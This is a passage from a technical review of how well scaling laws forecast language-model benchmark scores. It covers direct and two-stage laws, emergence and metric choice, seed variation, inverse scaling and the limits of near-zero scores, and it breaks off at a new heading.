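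A score forecast is least reliable in the middle of the benchmark's range, where the benchmark is most informative. A team that tests its method on small models scoring near the floor will see tiny errors and may expect similar accuracy for the next, larger model. If that model lands mid-range and scores 7 points less than predicted, progress may seem to have stalled, but an error of 0.03 nats in the loss forecast would explain the whole shortfall.

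The second curve has errors of its own. If the forecaster overestimates the loss by ΔL and places the midpoint too high by ΔL₀, the error in the score is approximately

$$\Delta p\approx k\,p(1-p)\,(\Delta L_0-\Delta L)$$

Errors in the same direction cancel, while errors in opposite directions add up.

### Forecasting the score directly

Krajewski and colleagues, a team at Apple, argue that forecasters can avoid this trouble by leaving out the loss. With Q as the accuracy and C as the training compute, their law is

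$$-\log Q=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}},\qquad\text{or}\qquad Q=e^{-A\,C^{-\alpha}}$$

It resembles OpenAI's law for HumanEval, but takes the logarithm of the average score, so it predicts the headline number itself. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale the score so that guessing counts as zero:

$$Q'=\frac{Q-Q_{\text{random}}}{1-Q_{\text{random}}}$$

This law is an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, and it is steepest where the score is 1/e, or about 37%. If α = 0.2 and a model scores 20%, successive tenfold increases in compute raise its score to 36, 53, 67, 77, 85 and 90%. The largest gain from a tenfold increase is 16.5 points and the last is 5, although the law is the same throughout.

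Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens, and evaluated the models on 12 benchmarks. For the main test, they fitted the law to models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, with compute budgets between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ operations. They left out models that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those scores were too noisy to help. They then used the law to predict scores for runs with up to 6.7 times the largest compute budget in the fit. The mean absolute error was 0.0203, or about 2 points, compared with 0.0254 for a broken power law with one break.

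The difference is small, and each formula was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks. The simple law did better on HumanEval and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, though its GSM8K prediction was still off by 5.6 points. The broken law did better on HellaSwag and LAMBADA, among others. When Krajewski and colleagues fitted the broken law to all their data, the break lay beyond their largest training run on every benchmark. Most of these breaks are so gradual that the curve bends long before it reaches them, so they are better interpreted as extra flexibility in the formula than as evidence of a coming regime change.

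The simple law also assumes that a perfect score is possible, so any lasting plateau below 100% contradicts it. Krajewski and colleagues therefore tried a version with a ceiling:

$$-\log Q=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}+E,\qquad Q_{\max}=e^{-E}$$

On HellaSwag, the fitted ceiling was 91%, and the forecast error fell from 3.0 points to 0.8. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, the ceiling was 90%, and the error fell from 1.5 points to 0.2. On seven benchmarks, the fitted ceiling was 100%. On WebQS, a set of factual questions, it was 51%, which the researchers think is probably wrong. The WebQS forecast still improved, so a good forecast a few times beyond the data doesn't confirm the fitted ceiling.

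### Do two stages really compound errors?

Krajewski and colleagues also compared their direct laws with two-stage forecasts, which predict the task loss from compute and then accuracy from that loss. They fitted every method to runs below 6 × 10²¹ operations and tested it on larger ones.

| Method | Mean error on larger runs (points) | R² on fitted runs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, simple law | 1.5 | 0.986 |
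| Direct, broken law | 2.0 | 0.993 |
| Two stages, straight line from loss to accuracy | 4.4 | 0.943 |
| Two stages, logistic curve from loss to accuracy | 4.7 | 0.974 |

R² is the share of the variation in the fitted data that a formula explains. The two-stage errors are about three times those of the simple law. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this difference to the second stage amplifying errors from the first.

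The paper describes these figures as averages over all benchmarks, but the numbers for both direct laws exactly match the averages over just five multiple-choice tests: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag. The comparison is therefore narrower than it appears. The paper also says that the two-stage methods often fit the training data better but extrapolate worse, which would be expected if errors compound across the two stages. On average, however, the two-stage methods also have the lower R² on the fitted runs, so a badly chosen second curve may explain some of their poor performance. The logistic version also has four free coefficients in that curve, on top of those for the loss, while the simple direct law has only two in total.

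The ladder experiments allow a more direct check, because Bhagia and colleagues tested the second stage separately, using the target model's actual loss. The relative errors for their 7-billion-parameter model show that errors from the two stages can compound or offset each other.

| Benchmark | Loss forecast (%) | Accuracy from true loss (%) | Full forecast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0 | 7.6 | 16.9 |
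| ARC-Easy | 13.3 | 4.5 | 9.4 |
| Social IQa | 4.3 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 11.4 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Winogrande | 4.5 | 23.7 | 8.9 |

On ARC-Challenge, the errors clearly compounded. On BoolQ and Winogrande, which Bhagia and colleagues excluded from their main results as too noisy, the full forecast was more accurate than the one that used the true loss. The errors in its two steps partly cancelled, which forecasters can't count on.

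Bhagia and colleagues also tried predicting accuracy from model size and data in a single step, and the average error rose above 30 points. This seems to contradict Krajewski and colleagues, but their forecasts stopped at 6.7 times the compute of the largest fitted run, while Bhagia and colleagues' extended to 80 or 200 times, and to models with far more tokens per parameter. Single-step prediction looks better over a short range with a steady recipe. Neither experiment shows which method is better at extrapolating a hundredfold.

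Unlike a direct forecast, a two-stage forecast also helps the developer locate the error when it fails. If the loss matches its predicted value but the benchmark score doesn't, the relationship between loss and score has changed or was fitted incorrectly. If the loss misses too, the developer should check the training run, the data and the loss fit.

### What a fixed recipe leaves untested

The main law of Krajewski and colleagues holds the number of tokens per parameter at 20. They extended it to other ratios with a formula modelled on Chinchilla's:

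$$-\log Q=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The mean error was 1.8 points on held-out runs, which included all runs at the study's highest ratio, 160 tokens per parameter. That is encouraging, but Bhagia and colleagues' smaller target model was trained on well over 500 tokens per parameter.

The training text matters even more. Krajewski and colleagues trained one series of models on 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics, and a second on C4 web text alone. In the second series, the law still fitted eight benchmarks well, but scores on the code and mathematics tests stayed at chance. The mixture was constant within each series, so the experiment supports fitting a separate law to each series, but not forecasting across a change of mixture. If a developer added code to its training data between two models, the HumanEval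 score could depart abruptly from the old curve even if compute stayed the same.

All their models were also ordinary transformers (the standard language-model architecture), evaluated straight after pretraining. They didn't test mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token, or any later training on instructions and preferences. Their direct law for the pretrained model can't predict how much either will add to a released product's score.

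A model's HumanEval score also rises with the number of attempts, k, if it may submit k programs and succeeds when any one of them passes. Krajewski and colleagues fitted a law in which log(−log Q) depends on log C, log k and their product. They calibrated it on small budgets and at most 32 attempts, and its mean error on the remaining data was 2.8 points. If a forecaster compares a predicted score for one attempt with a result for many, the model may appear to have beaten the trend because the test conditions differ.

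### Forecasts from released models

Controlled series like these are expensive, and companies rarely publish theirs. Ruan and colleagues (2024) proposed observational scaling laws, which use models that different organisations have already released. Scores on many benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, so a few underlying factors can summarise most of the variation. A forecaster can then relate these factors to compute and to performance on other tasks. This approach covers many more models than any one laboratory could train, but the models differ in data, architecture and later training. Bhagia and colleagues think that pooling model families makes forecasts less accurate for planning a specific family.

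Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ask a question that suits such mixed data better. Instead of predicting a typical score, they estimate what the best-trained models can attain for a given amount of pretraining compute. Their data come from about 5,000 existing model evaluations and 2,400 new ones, on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fit the curve

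$$q(C)=y_0+H\,\sigma(a+b\log_{10}C)$$

so that 98% of models fall on or below it. Here y₀ is the lower limit, H is the height of the rise, and a and b set its position and steepness. Using the 98th percentile avoids making the curve depend on a single freak result.

At 10²⁴ operations, the estimated attainable scores are 83% on IFEval (a test of following explicit instructions), 54% on the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, and 42% on GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions). These scores are for models after instruction tuning and other post-training, although the operation count covers only pretraining.

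To test whether the relation stays stable, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted the curve to the models in one period and checked what share of the models in the next period stayed below it. On four benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), the share was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Newer models exceeded the old curve too often on the MATH problems and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval.

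Zhang and colleagues compared successive periods only where the periods' compute ranges overlapped, so this is a test of stability over time, not of extrapolation to larger models. Knowing the compute also helped less than one might expect, lowering the average calibration error in the next period from 3.6 percentage points with a constant boundary to 2.2 with the S-curve.

The newly evaluated models extend the check to March 2026. The old curves still lay above the best results in this group, with exceptions mainly on MATH, but a curve drawn much too high would also pass this check. In a separate fit based on model size and date, the attainable MATH score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, and its attainable MMLU-Pro score rose from 15% to 52%. The MMLU-Pro rise doesn't necessarily contradict the stable relation with compute, because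 developers may have trained later models of the same size on more text.

Zhang and colleagues also found that, after pretraining alone, models were already close to the attainable score on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval. Post-training therefore has more room to move the curve on MATH and IFEval, and those are the tests where it moved. A forecaster can check for such a shift by counting how many new models score above the curve at their level of compute. If the old relation still holds, about 2 in 100 should. If 10 in 100 do, better training methods have probably shifted the curve, unless the new models' training data included the test questions or the compute estimates are too low.

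## Why do benchmark scores jump or stall while loss falls smoothly?

Many benchmark scores don't follow loss along the single smooth curve that a two-stage forecast assumes. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found irregular curves more often than regular ones in the tasks that Gadre and colleagues studied. Even when pretraining loss falls smoothly, a score may stay near chance while compute grows a hundredfold and then climb steeply, or it may fall before it rises.

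Some jumps and stalls come from the way a test is scored, and a forecaster could predict them by scoring small models with a better metric. Others reflect something the model has or hasn't learned. Researchers still disagree about how many are of each kind.

### Emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance, so extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

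One of their examples is a set of arithmetic problems, such as adding two three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and Google's LaMDA models until about 10²³. On MMLU, models trained with 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did clearly better. Wei and colleagues stress that a task's threshold isn't fixed, since better training data can lower it.

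When a benchmark curve is flat, a forecaster can easily mistake a shortage of scale for a limit of the method. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, GPT-3 and Chinchilla scored at chance even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers thought the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later scored above chance without that change, through greater scale, at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

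Wei and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answers for six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. This loss was already falling among small models whose scores had not changed.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that most reported jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the answer counts only if all n tokens are right. If the errors are independent,

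$$\text{accuracy}=p^{\,n}=e^{-n\ell},\qquad \ell=-\ln p$$

where ℓ is the loss per answer token.

| Per-token accuracy | Loss per token (nats) | Ten-token answers right | Thirty-token answers right | Average wrong tokens in thirty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 11% | 0.1% | 6.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 35% | 4% | 3.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 60% | 21% | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 90% | 74% | 0.3 |

The last column falls steadily as the model improves. The score on thirty-token answers stays near zero through the first two rows and then rises sharply, without any sudden change in the model.

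If ℓ falls as a power law in compute, this formula has the same form as the direct law of Krajewski and colleagues, with their coefficient A proportional to answer length. A longer answer then moves the S-curve to the right without changing its shape. With an exponent of 0.2, a model needs 3⁵ = 243 times as much compute to reach the same score on thirty-token answers as on ten-token answers, so a jump of this kind is predictable in principle.

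Small tests make the jump look sharper. If each answer requires thirty correct tokens, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.80 would score exactly zero on a 100-question test nearly nine times in ten, and a reader of the graph would conclude that the model couldn't do the task at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked both points on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, scores for the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict metric but generated many more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also produced artificial jumps in image models, where nobody had reported emergence, by choosing suitable metrics.

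The independence assumption is false, as they acknowledge. If a model tends to get whole answers right or whole answers wrong, its accuracy is higher than pⁿ. In the extreme case, its accuracy equals p and there is no jump. The table therefore probably overstates how sharp the jump is on real tests.

Their survey of BIG-Bench is harder to interpret. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had hand-labelled appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. This is suggestive, but it would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two metrics. The remaining abilities aren't proven cases of emergence either, since some of the other metrics are also nonlinear.

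### Thresholds that survive a change of metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted benchmark scores against pretraining loss instead of compute. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, along with 28 smaller runs, and tested them on 12 benchmarks in English and Chinese. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam collection C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2.

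They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct answer began to improve at the same loss threshold as accuracy. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (lower is better), improved before the threshold. But a model can lower its Brier score without learning any answers, by spreading its probability more evenly across the options. On a four-option question, putting all the probability on a random option gives an average score of 1.5, while giving each option 25% gives 0.75. No model scored below 0.75 until its loss fell below the threshold.

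This is good evidence that strict scoring doesn't explain the jump on MMLU and C-Eval. The case is weaker for GSM8K, because Du and colleagues didn't rescore it, and a GSM8K answer is right or wrong as a whole. The multiple-choice format probably isn't the cause either. RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start, and Du and colleagues suspect that difficulty explains the difference.

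A threshold in loss implies a threshold in model size. If the amount of data stays fixed, loss follows L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where N is model size and L∞ is the floor, and the ability appears at

$$N^{*}=N_0\,(\eta-L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

where η is the threshold loss. Under the C4 law used earlier, lowering the threshold from 2.2 to 2.1 nats multiplies the compute needed by about 8, and lowering it again to 2.0 multiplies it by another 25.

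A forecaster whose models all have losses above the threshold η can't estimate η from their benchmark scores, because those scores are all at chance. The forecaster also can't reuse the figure of 2.2, because losses measured on different text or with different tokenizers aren't comparable. Du and colleagues add that further thresholds at larger scales aren't guaranteed.

### Probability on the wrong answers

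Multiple-choice tests have another source of irregularity, which a continuous metric doesn't remove. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a multiple-choice score, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, the paper calculates how closely the score tracked training compute within each family.

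On ARC-Challenge, when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer, its correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Dividing that probability by the total for all the listed options reduced the share to about 40%. Converting the result to a Brier score made little difference, but converting it to accuracy weakened the correlation further.

Most of the mismatch between loss and benchmark scores comes from changes in the probabilities of wrong options. Suppose a larger model doubles the probability of the right answer from 2% to 4%, which lowers the loss on that answer from 3.9 to 3.2 nats. If the probability of one wrong option rises from 1% to 5% at the same time, the model's choice changes from right to wrong. Task loss, which Bhagia and colleagues used for their forecasts, reflects only the higher probability of the right answer.

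Averaging over many questions removes some of this noise, but not if a whole group of questions shares the same tempting mistake. The finding also narrows the 2023 argument, because switching to the Brier score may smooth a model family's average curve but doesn't make individual questions predictable. The researchers suggest that scaling laws for the wrong options might be possible.

### Luck in a single training run

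Scaling graphs usually show one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained many models at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. In one experiment, they trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. As the models grew, the share of successful runs increased gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

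The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. The clusters appeared abruptly at three layers or a width of two attention heads, and no run succeeded below that size. The minimum model size for the skill was therefore well below the size at which most runs showed it.

Random variation between training runs can make a gradual trend look like a sudden jump. Suppose the probability that a run acquires a skill rises in equal steps across five model sizes, from 10% to 30, 50, 70 and 90%. A developer who trains one model per size will see a single clean jump 57% of the time, at a size that depends on luck. In another 41% of cases, at least one model will have the skill while a larger one lacks it. In the remaining 2%, either all five models will have the skill or none will.

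To get closer to real language models, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and reset the final attention layer and the output layer. They then trained 80 copies of each on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU data, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. With 10%, one cluster of copies stayed near zero and another did no worse than guessing. Above 20%, all of them scored at about the level of guessing or better. The copies of the larger model already did so at 10%. Loss measured on the MMLU answers also formed clusters, but ordinary pretraining loss had a smooth distribution with a single peak.

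These experiments differ greatly from training a large model. Much of the MMLU jump concerns the answer format, and resetting two layers only imitates an independent run. The results also do not fit easily with Du and colleagues' finding that models with equal loss scored alike. Perhaps luck matters mainly near the minimum scale for a skill and matters less after that, as the successful cluster grows. Testing this on large models would take many full training runs, which nobody is likely to pay for.

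### How a smooth total can hide sudden gains

A model can acquire skills abruptly while its total loss falls smoothly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that knowledge and skills come in discrete pieces, called quanta. Under this hypothesis, a network learns the most useful quanta first, and how often text requires each one falls as a power law in its rank by usefulness.

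Suppose text needs skill number k with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+α), and learning any skill saves the same amount of loss each time the skill is needed. After the model has learned the n most common skills, the loss above the floor is proportional to

$$\sum_{k>n}k^{-(1+\alpha)}\approx\frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

The remaining loss follows a power law in the number of skills learned, n, with exponent α, so learning the next skill removes a fraction α/n of it. If α = 0.5, the thousandth skill removes about 0.05% of the remaining loss, too little to notice on a loss curve. Yet a benchmark that depends entirely on that skill could go from chance to nearly perfect, while one that draws on hundreds of skills of different frequencies would rise gradually.

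Michaud and colleagues confirmed the predicted power law on toy datasets. For real language models, they automatically grouped predictions into skills and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly matched the observed scaling exponent. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The theory is therefore a plausible but incomplete explanation of why total loss falls smoothly.

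Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such sudden gains directly. A model's loss changes during training because its parameters move, and they split this movement into separate directions. They chose directions in which the loss surface curves most strongly at various points in training. For each example x, they then estimated how much of the change in loss came from each direction b:

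$$\Delta L(x)\approx\sum_b\langle b,\nabla L(x)\rangle\,\langle b,\Delta\theta\rangle$$

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss on that example, and Δθ is the change in parameters between two saved versions of the model. The full method, called POLCA, adds a correction for curvature. Finally, the researchers grouped examples whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction, assuming that these examples depend on the same skill.

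They first applied this to a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Its average loss flattened after about 1,000 steps.

| What the researchers grouped by | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a breakthrough after step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each example | 51% | 0% |
| Change in that loss | 52% | 0% |
| Change due to each parameter | 79% | 2% |
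| Change due to each direction (POLCA) | 97% | 36% |

Grouping by ordinary loss separated the digit positions, but only POLCA isolated carrying, the step in which a 1 passes to the next column. The comparison somewhat favors POLCA, because it groups separately in dozens of directions and so has more chances of finding a pure group. But one of its two leading directions alone produced a group that was 90% carries.

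In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups that matched grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some of these groups showed sudden gains while their ordinary loss fell smoothly. Kangaslahti and colleagues tested only small models, and the method would be hard to use on larger ones because it needs many saved versions of the model. They also studied gains during one training run, so their results don't directly show that larger models will gain skills suddenly.

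*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes during training, which appeared in several continuous measures at the same time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that metric choice explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. Researchers don't yet know which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

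If averages conceal gains of this kind, the losses on individual tokens should predict benchmark scores better than their average does. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a neural network that forecasts the rest of a model's accuracy curve from its early part. On all ten benchmarks in the main comparison, the version that received token-level probabilities was more accurate than the version that received only their average. On HellaSwag, the token-level version had an error of 0.5 points and the average-only version 1.8. A version with no loss data also did better than the average-only version on eight of the ten benchmarks.

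### Stalls and reversals

Some scores get worse as models grow, a pattern called inverse scaling. If the scores later recover, the scaling is U-shaped. One explanation is that the test contains an easier distractor task, which models learn before the real one. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) gives the example of NeQA, a test made by adding a negation to ordinary science questions. Small models guess, while somewhat larger ones know the science but overlook the "not", so they choose the wrong answer more often than chance.

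Steady improvement in two skills is enough to produce this curve. Suppose each question on a test has two options and a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the relevant fact. When it does know the fact, it answers correctly only if it also handles the negation in the question.

| Model | Knows the fact | Handles the negation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 0% | 30% |
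| C | 80% | 30% | 34% |
| D | 95% | 90% | 88% |

A forecaster with only the first three scores would have little reason to expect the fourth. Something similar happened with Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome. *Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Practice* (2023) notes that earlier models did worse with scale until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Variation between random seeds can also produce a dip. In a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size because fewer runs succeeded, even though accuracy among the successful runs kept rising. With one run per size, a forecaster couldn't tell this dip from one caused by a distractor.

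A benchmark score can also stall because opposite trends cancel. If easy questions go from 40% to 46% while an equal number of hard ones go from 25% to 19%, the average stays at 32.5%. Wu and Lo found this pattern in results from 56 models. They divided MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty and scored each model on the probability it gave the correct option relative to the other options. On the hardest questions, performance fell and then rose. On the easiest, it rose, fell, and then rose again. The two trends roughly offset each other until performance on the easy questions began its second rise, at about the scale where overall accuracy began to rise sharply. Five BIG-Bench tasks showed similar patterns to varying degrees.

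Wu and Lo suspect that distractors explain the results on the hard questions. One question asks where heat does not flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the correct option a probability of only 18%, compared with 29% for the option that would be right without the "not" and 29% for another wrong option, so overlooking the "not" is at most part of the explanation. For the easy questions, they suggest double descent, in which larger models first overfit and then generalise better at still larger sizes.

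The way the questions were sorted may exaggerate the pattern. Difficulty was rated by the performance of models below the jump, and those same models were then plotted. Questions on which these models happened to favour the right option therefore went into the easy group, and those on which they happened to favour a wrong one went into the hard group. This would make the groups look further apart than they are, and the gap would shrink among larger models that weren't used for sorting. That can't explain why the easy questions also improved after the jump, but it would be safer to sort with one set of models and plot another.

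Wu and Lo also used the pattern for forecasting. They fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions using only models below the jump, averaged the two, and converted the result to accuracy. This method predicted the rise on three benchmarks better than an ordinary S-curve. But they located each jump by eye from the full data and chose curves flexible enough to match the shapes they had already seen. A fair test would need a benchmark that hasn't jumped yet.

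A score may also stall because of a ceiling or faulty questions.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

A forecaster can try to tell the mechanisms apart by changing the metric, splitting the questions, or plotting the score against loss instead of compute. Each mechanism should produce different results, though several of the entries below are inferences that nobody has tested at large scale.

| Mechanism | With a continuous metric | With questions split by difficulty | Against loss |
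|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing scoring | The jump becomes a gradual rise | Short answers improve before long ones | A steep but smooth curve |
| Loss threshold | The flat stretch remains | Easier tasks may have no flat stretch | Models of all sizes leave chance at the same loss |
| Seed variation | Runs still form two clusters | The clusters may remain within each group | Runs with similar loss score very differently |
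| Competing wrong options | Irregularity remains if the metric compares options | Questions with a tempting wrong option are the least regular | Individual questions scatter around the curve |
| A rare skill learned suddenly | The jump remains | Splitting by skill is more informative | The score jumps while total loss barely changes |
| A distractor task | The dip remains | The dip is confined to questions with the trap | The score falls and then rises as loss falls |
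| Opposite trends that cancel | The average may stay flat | The groups move in opposite directions | The average is flat and then rises |

The choice of continuous metric matters. On Persian-QA, a Persian question-answering task, Wu and Lo's probability-based score rose smoothly where accuracy had jumped, but on MMLU and arithmetic it still rose sharply. A smooth loss on the correct answer is weaker evidence that a jump is an artefact, because that loss leaves out the wrong options. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends changing the prompt as well as the metric, and looking for a mechanism inside the model. Changing the prompt is particularly useful on multiple-choice tests, where learning the answer format can produce a jump by itself.

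Plotting benchmark scores against loss also helps distinguish a more efficient training method from a change in the relationship between loss and score. If a new method reaches a given loss with less compute, the score will jump on a graph against compute but stay on the old curve against loss. A change in the text mixture or post-training can move the score off both curves.

Outsiders can rarely plot a commercial model's score against its loss, because that requires the probabilities the model assigns to each token. They can usually still split the questions into groups and score each group separately, which requires only a record of which answers were right. If the average is flat while scores rise on one group and fall on another, that is a reason to doubt that the method has reached its limit, provided that the models used to sort the questions are different from the models being plotted.

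## How often do benchmark forecasts fail, and what improves them?

In the fullest count of how many benchmarks follow a smooth curve, Lourie, Hu and Cho plotted 46 tasks against validation loss and found that 18 (39%) improved predictably. They used results from Gadre and colleagues, who had tested their models on all 46 tasks but averaged only 17 of them in their main forecast.

They called a task predictable if its score lay close to a straight line after an exponential transformation of the loss, the formula Gadre and colleagues used. They sorted the other 28 tasks into five groups. Scores on inverse tasks got worse as loss fell, and scores on nonmonotonic tasks changed direction. Noisy tasks had too much scatter for a usable fit, and trendless tasks had no clear direction. Scores on breakthrough tasks followed an S-curve, staying flat and then climbing. The paper gives no numerical cutoff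 for a close fit, so another reader of the same graphs might classify a few tasks differently.

The 39% is the share of tasks for which Lourie, Hu and Cho judged that a law described the complete curve well. They did not hide the largest models and try to predict them, so it is not a success rate for forecasts. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, cite the result as showing that only a minority of these laws extrapolate reliably, which the analysis did not test. Some tasks with a good fit would probably extrapolate badly, but a forecaster might predict a breakthrough task quite well with an S-curve if the small models' scores have already started to rise. The share also depends on the choice of tasks. Even if these 46 were a random sample of all benchmarks, which they aren't, the 95% confidence interval would run from about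 26% to 54%.

### The same models against a different text

Researchers compare models trained on different text by measuring their losses on one shared validation text, and the choice of that text can change the conclusion.

Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama. On HellaSwag, both groups followed the same curve when the validation text was C4. When the validation text was code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed much better, scoring higher even at a worse loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the RedPajama models looked better with C4 as the validation text, and the C4 models looked better with code.

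Only the models' horizontal positions change between these graphs, while their scores stay the same. A plausible reason for the shift is that RedPajama includes a lot of code. Training on code lowers a model's loss on code without improving its grasp of everyday scenes as much. A developer who adds code to the training mixture could therefore see a new model fall below the old curve of score against loss and wrongly conclude that the method had stopped working.

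### The same task in two projects

Lourie, Hu and Cho then compared the results of Gadre and colleagues with those of DataDecide, a set of models that Magnusson and colleagues released in 2025 for comparing training datasets. The two projects had ten tasks in common. To put both on the same horizontal axis, Lourie, Hu and Cho measured the C4 loss of 200 DataDecide checkpoints, from models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters.

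Lourie, Hu and Cho highlight three tasks whose trends differed between the two projects. MMLU scores rose in both, but with different shapes and amounts of noise. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in the older results and followed a clean scaling law in the newer ones. The projects differed in architecture, prompts, answer format and the number of worked examples in the prompt, and the older one used fewer answer options for CommonsenseQA, so the comparison can't identify which difference mattered. Lourie, Hu and Cho left a fourth task, Social IQa, out of their analysis because the older project's software had a wrong answer key for it, an error that can easily be mistaken for a property of the models.

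Scores on the third task, a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, showed a trend in the older results but not in the DataDecide results. Lourie, Hu and Cho attribute the missing trend to the narrow range of losses among the DataDecide models, so the two results don't really conflict. Suppose a score rises by 20 points for each nat of loss removed, with random scatter of 2 points. With ten models spread evenly over a full nat, the estimated slope has a standard error of about 2. If they span only a tenth of a nat, the standard error is about 20, as large as the slope itself, and the trend can't be distinguished from noise.

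This problem gets worse at the frontier. Under the C4 law used earlier, the loss falls by only 0.08 nats between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations. The scores of a handful of large models can therefore appear to have no trend against loss, even if the relation between loss and score is unchanged.

Lourie, Hu and Cho acknowledge that the two projects may share unnoticed biases. They also limit their conclusion to current practice, and point out that neural networks were hard to train until researchers learned how to design and initialise them. Better measurement might make benchmark scaling more regular too.

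### Why near-zero scores mislead

Many attempts to improve measurement focus on benchmarks where small models score near zero. A standard forecast fits an S-curve to these scores, but they barely constrain it. Suppose one model scores 1% and a second, with ten times the compute, scores 2%. A logistic curve through those two points predicts 14% after three more tenfold increases in compute. If the second score is 1.5%, the prediction is 5%, and if it is 3%, the prediction is 47%. On a 256-question test with one attempt per question, a score of 2% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the test can't reliably distinguish these three second scores.

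Van Adrichem and colleagues found that forecasts for one benchmark can be too high or too low, depending on which models are fitted. They used the Delphi suite, with twelve compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations, to forecast the largest model's score on GSM8K. That model scored 25.9%, while every model below 10²² operations scored between 0.5% and 2%. The standard S-curve overshot when fitted to the three smallest budgets, which were at most 1/5,600 of the target's compute. It undershot by 13 points when fitted to all models up to 10²⁰ operations, and still by 12 points when models up to 10²² were added.

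This is probably because a small upward fluctuation among three scores can produce a steep curve, while many scores near zero pull the curve down. A forecaster could have announced a slowdown after the first forecast and an acceleration after the second, even though the model was the same.

### Sampling until something passes

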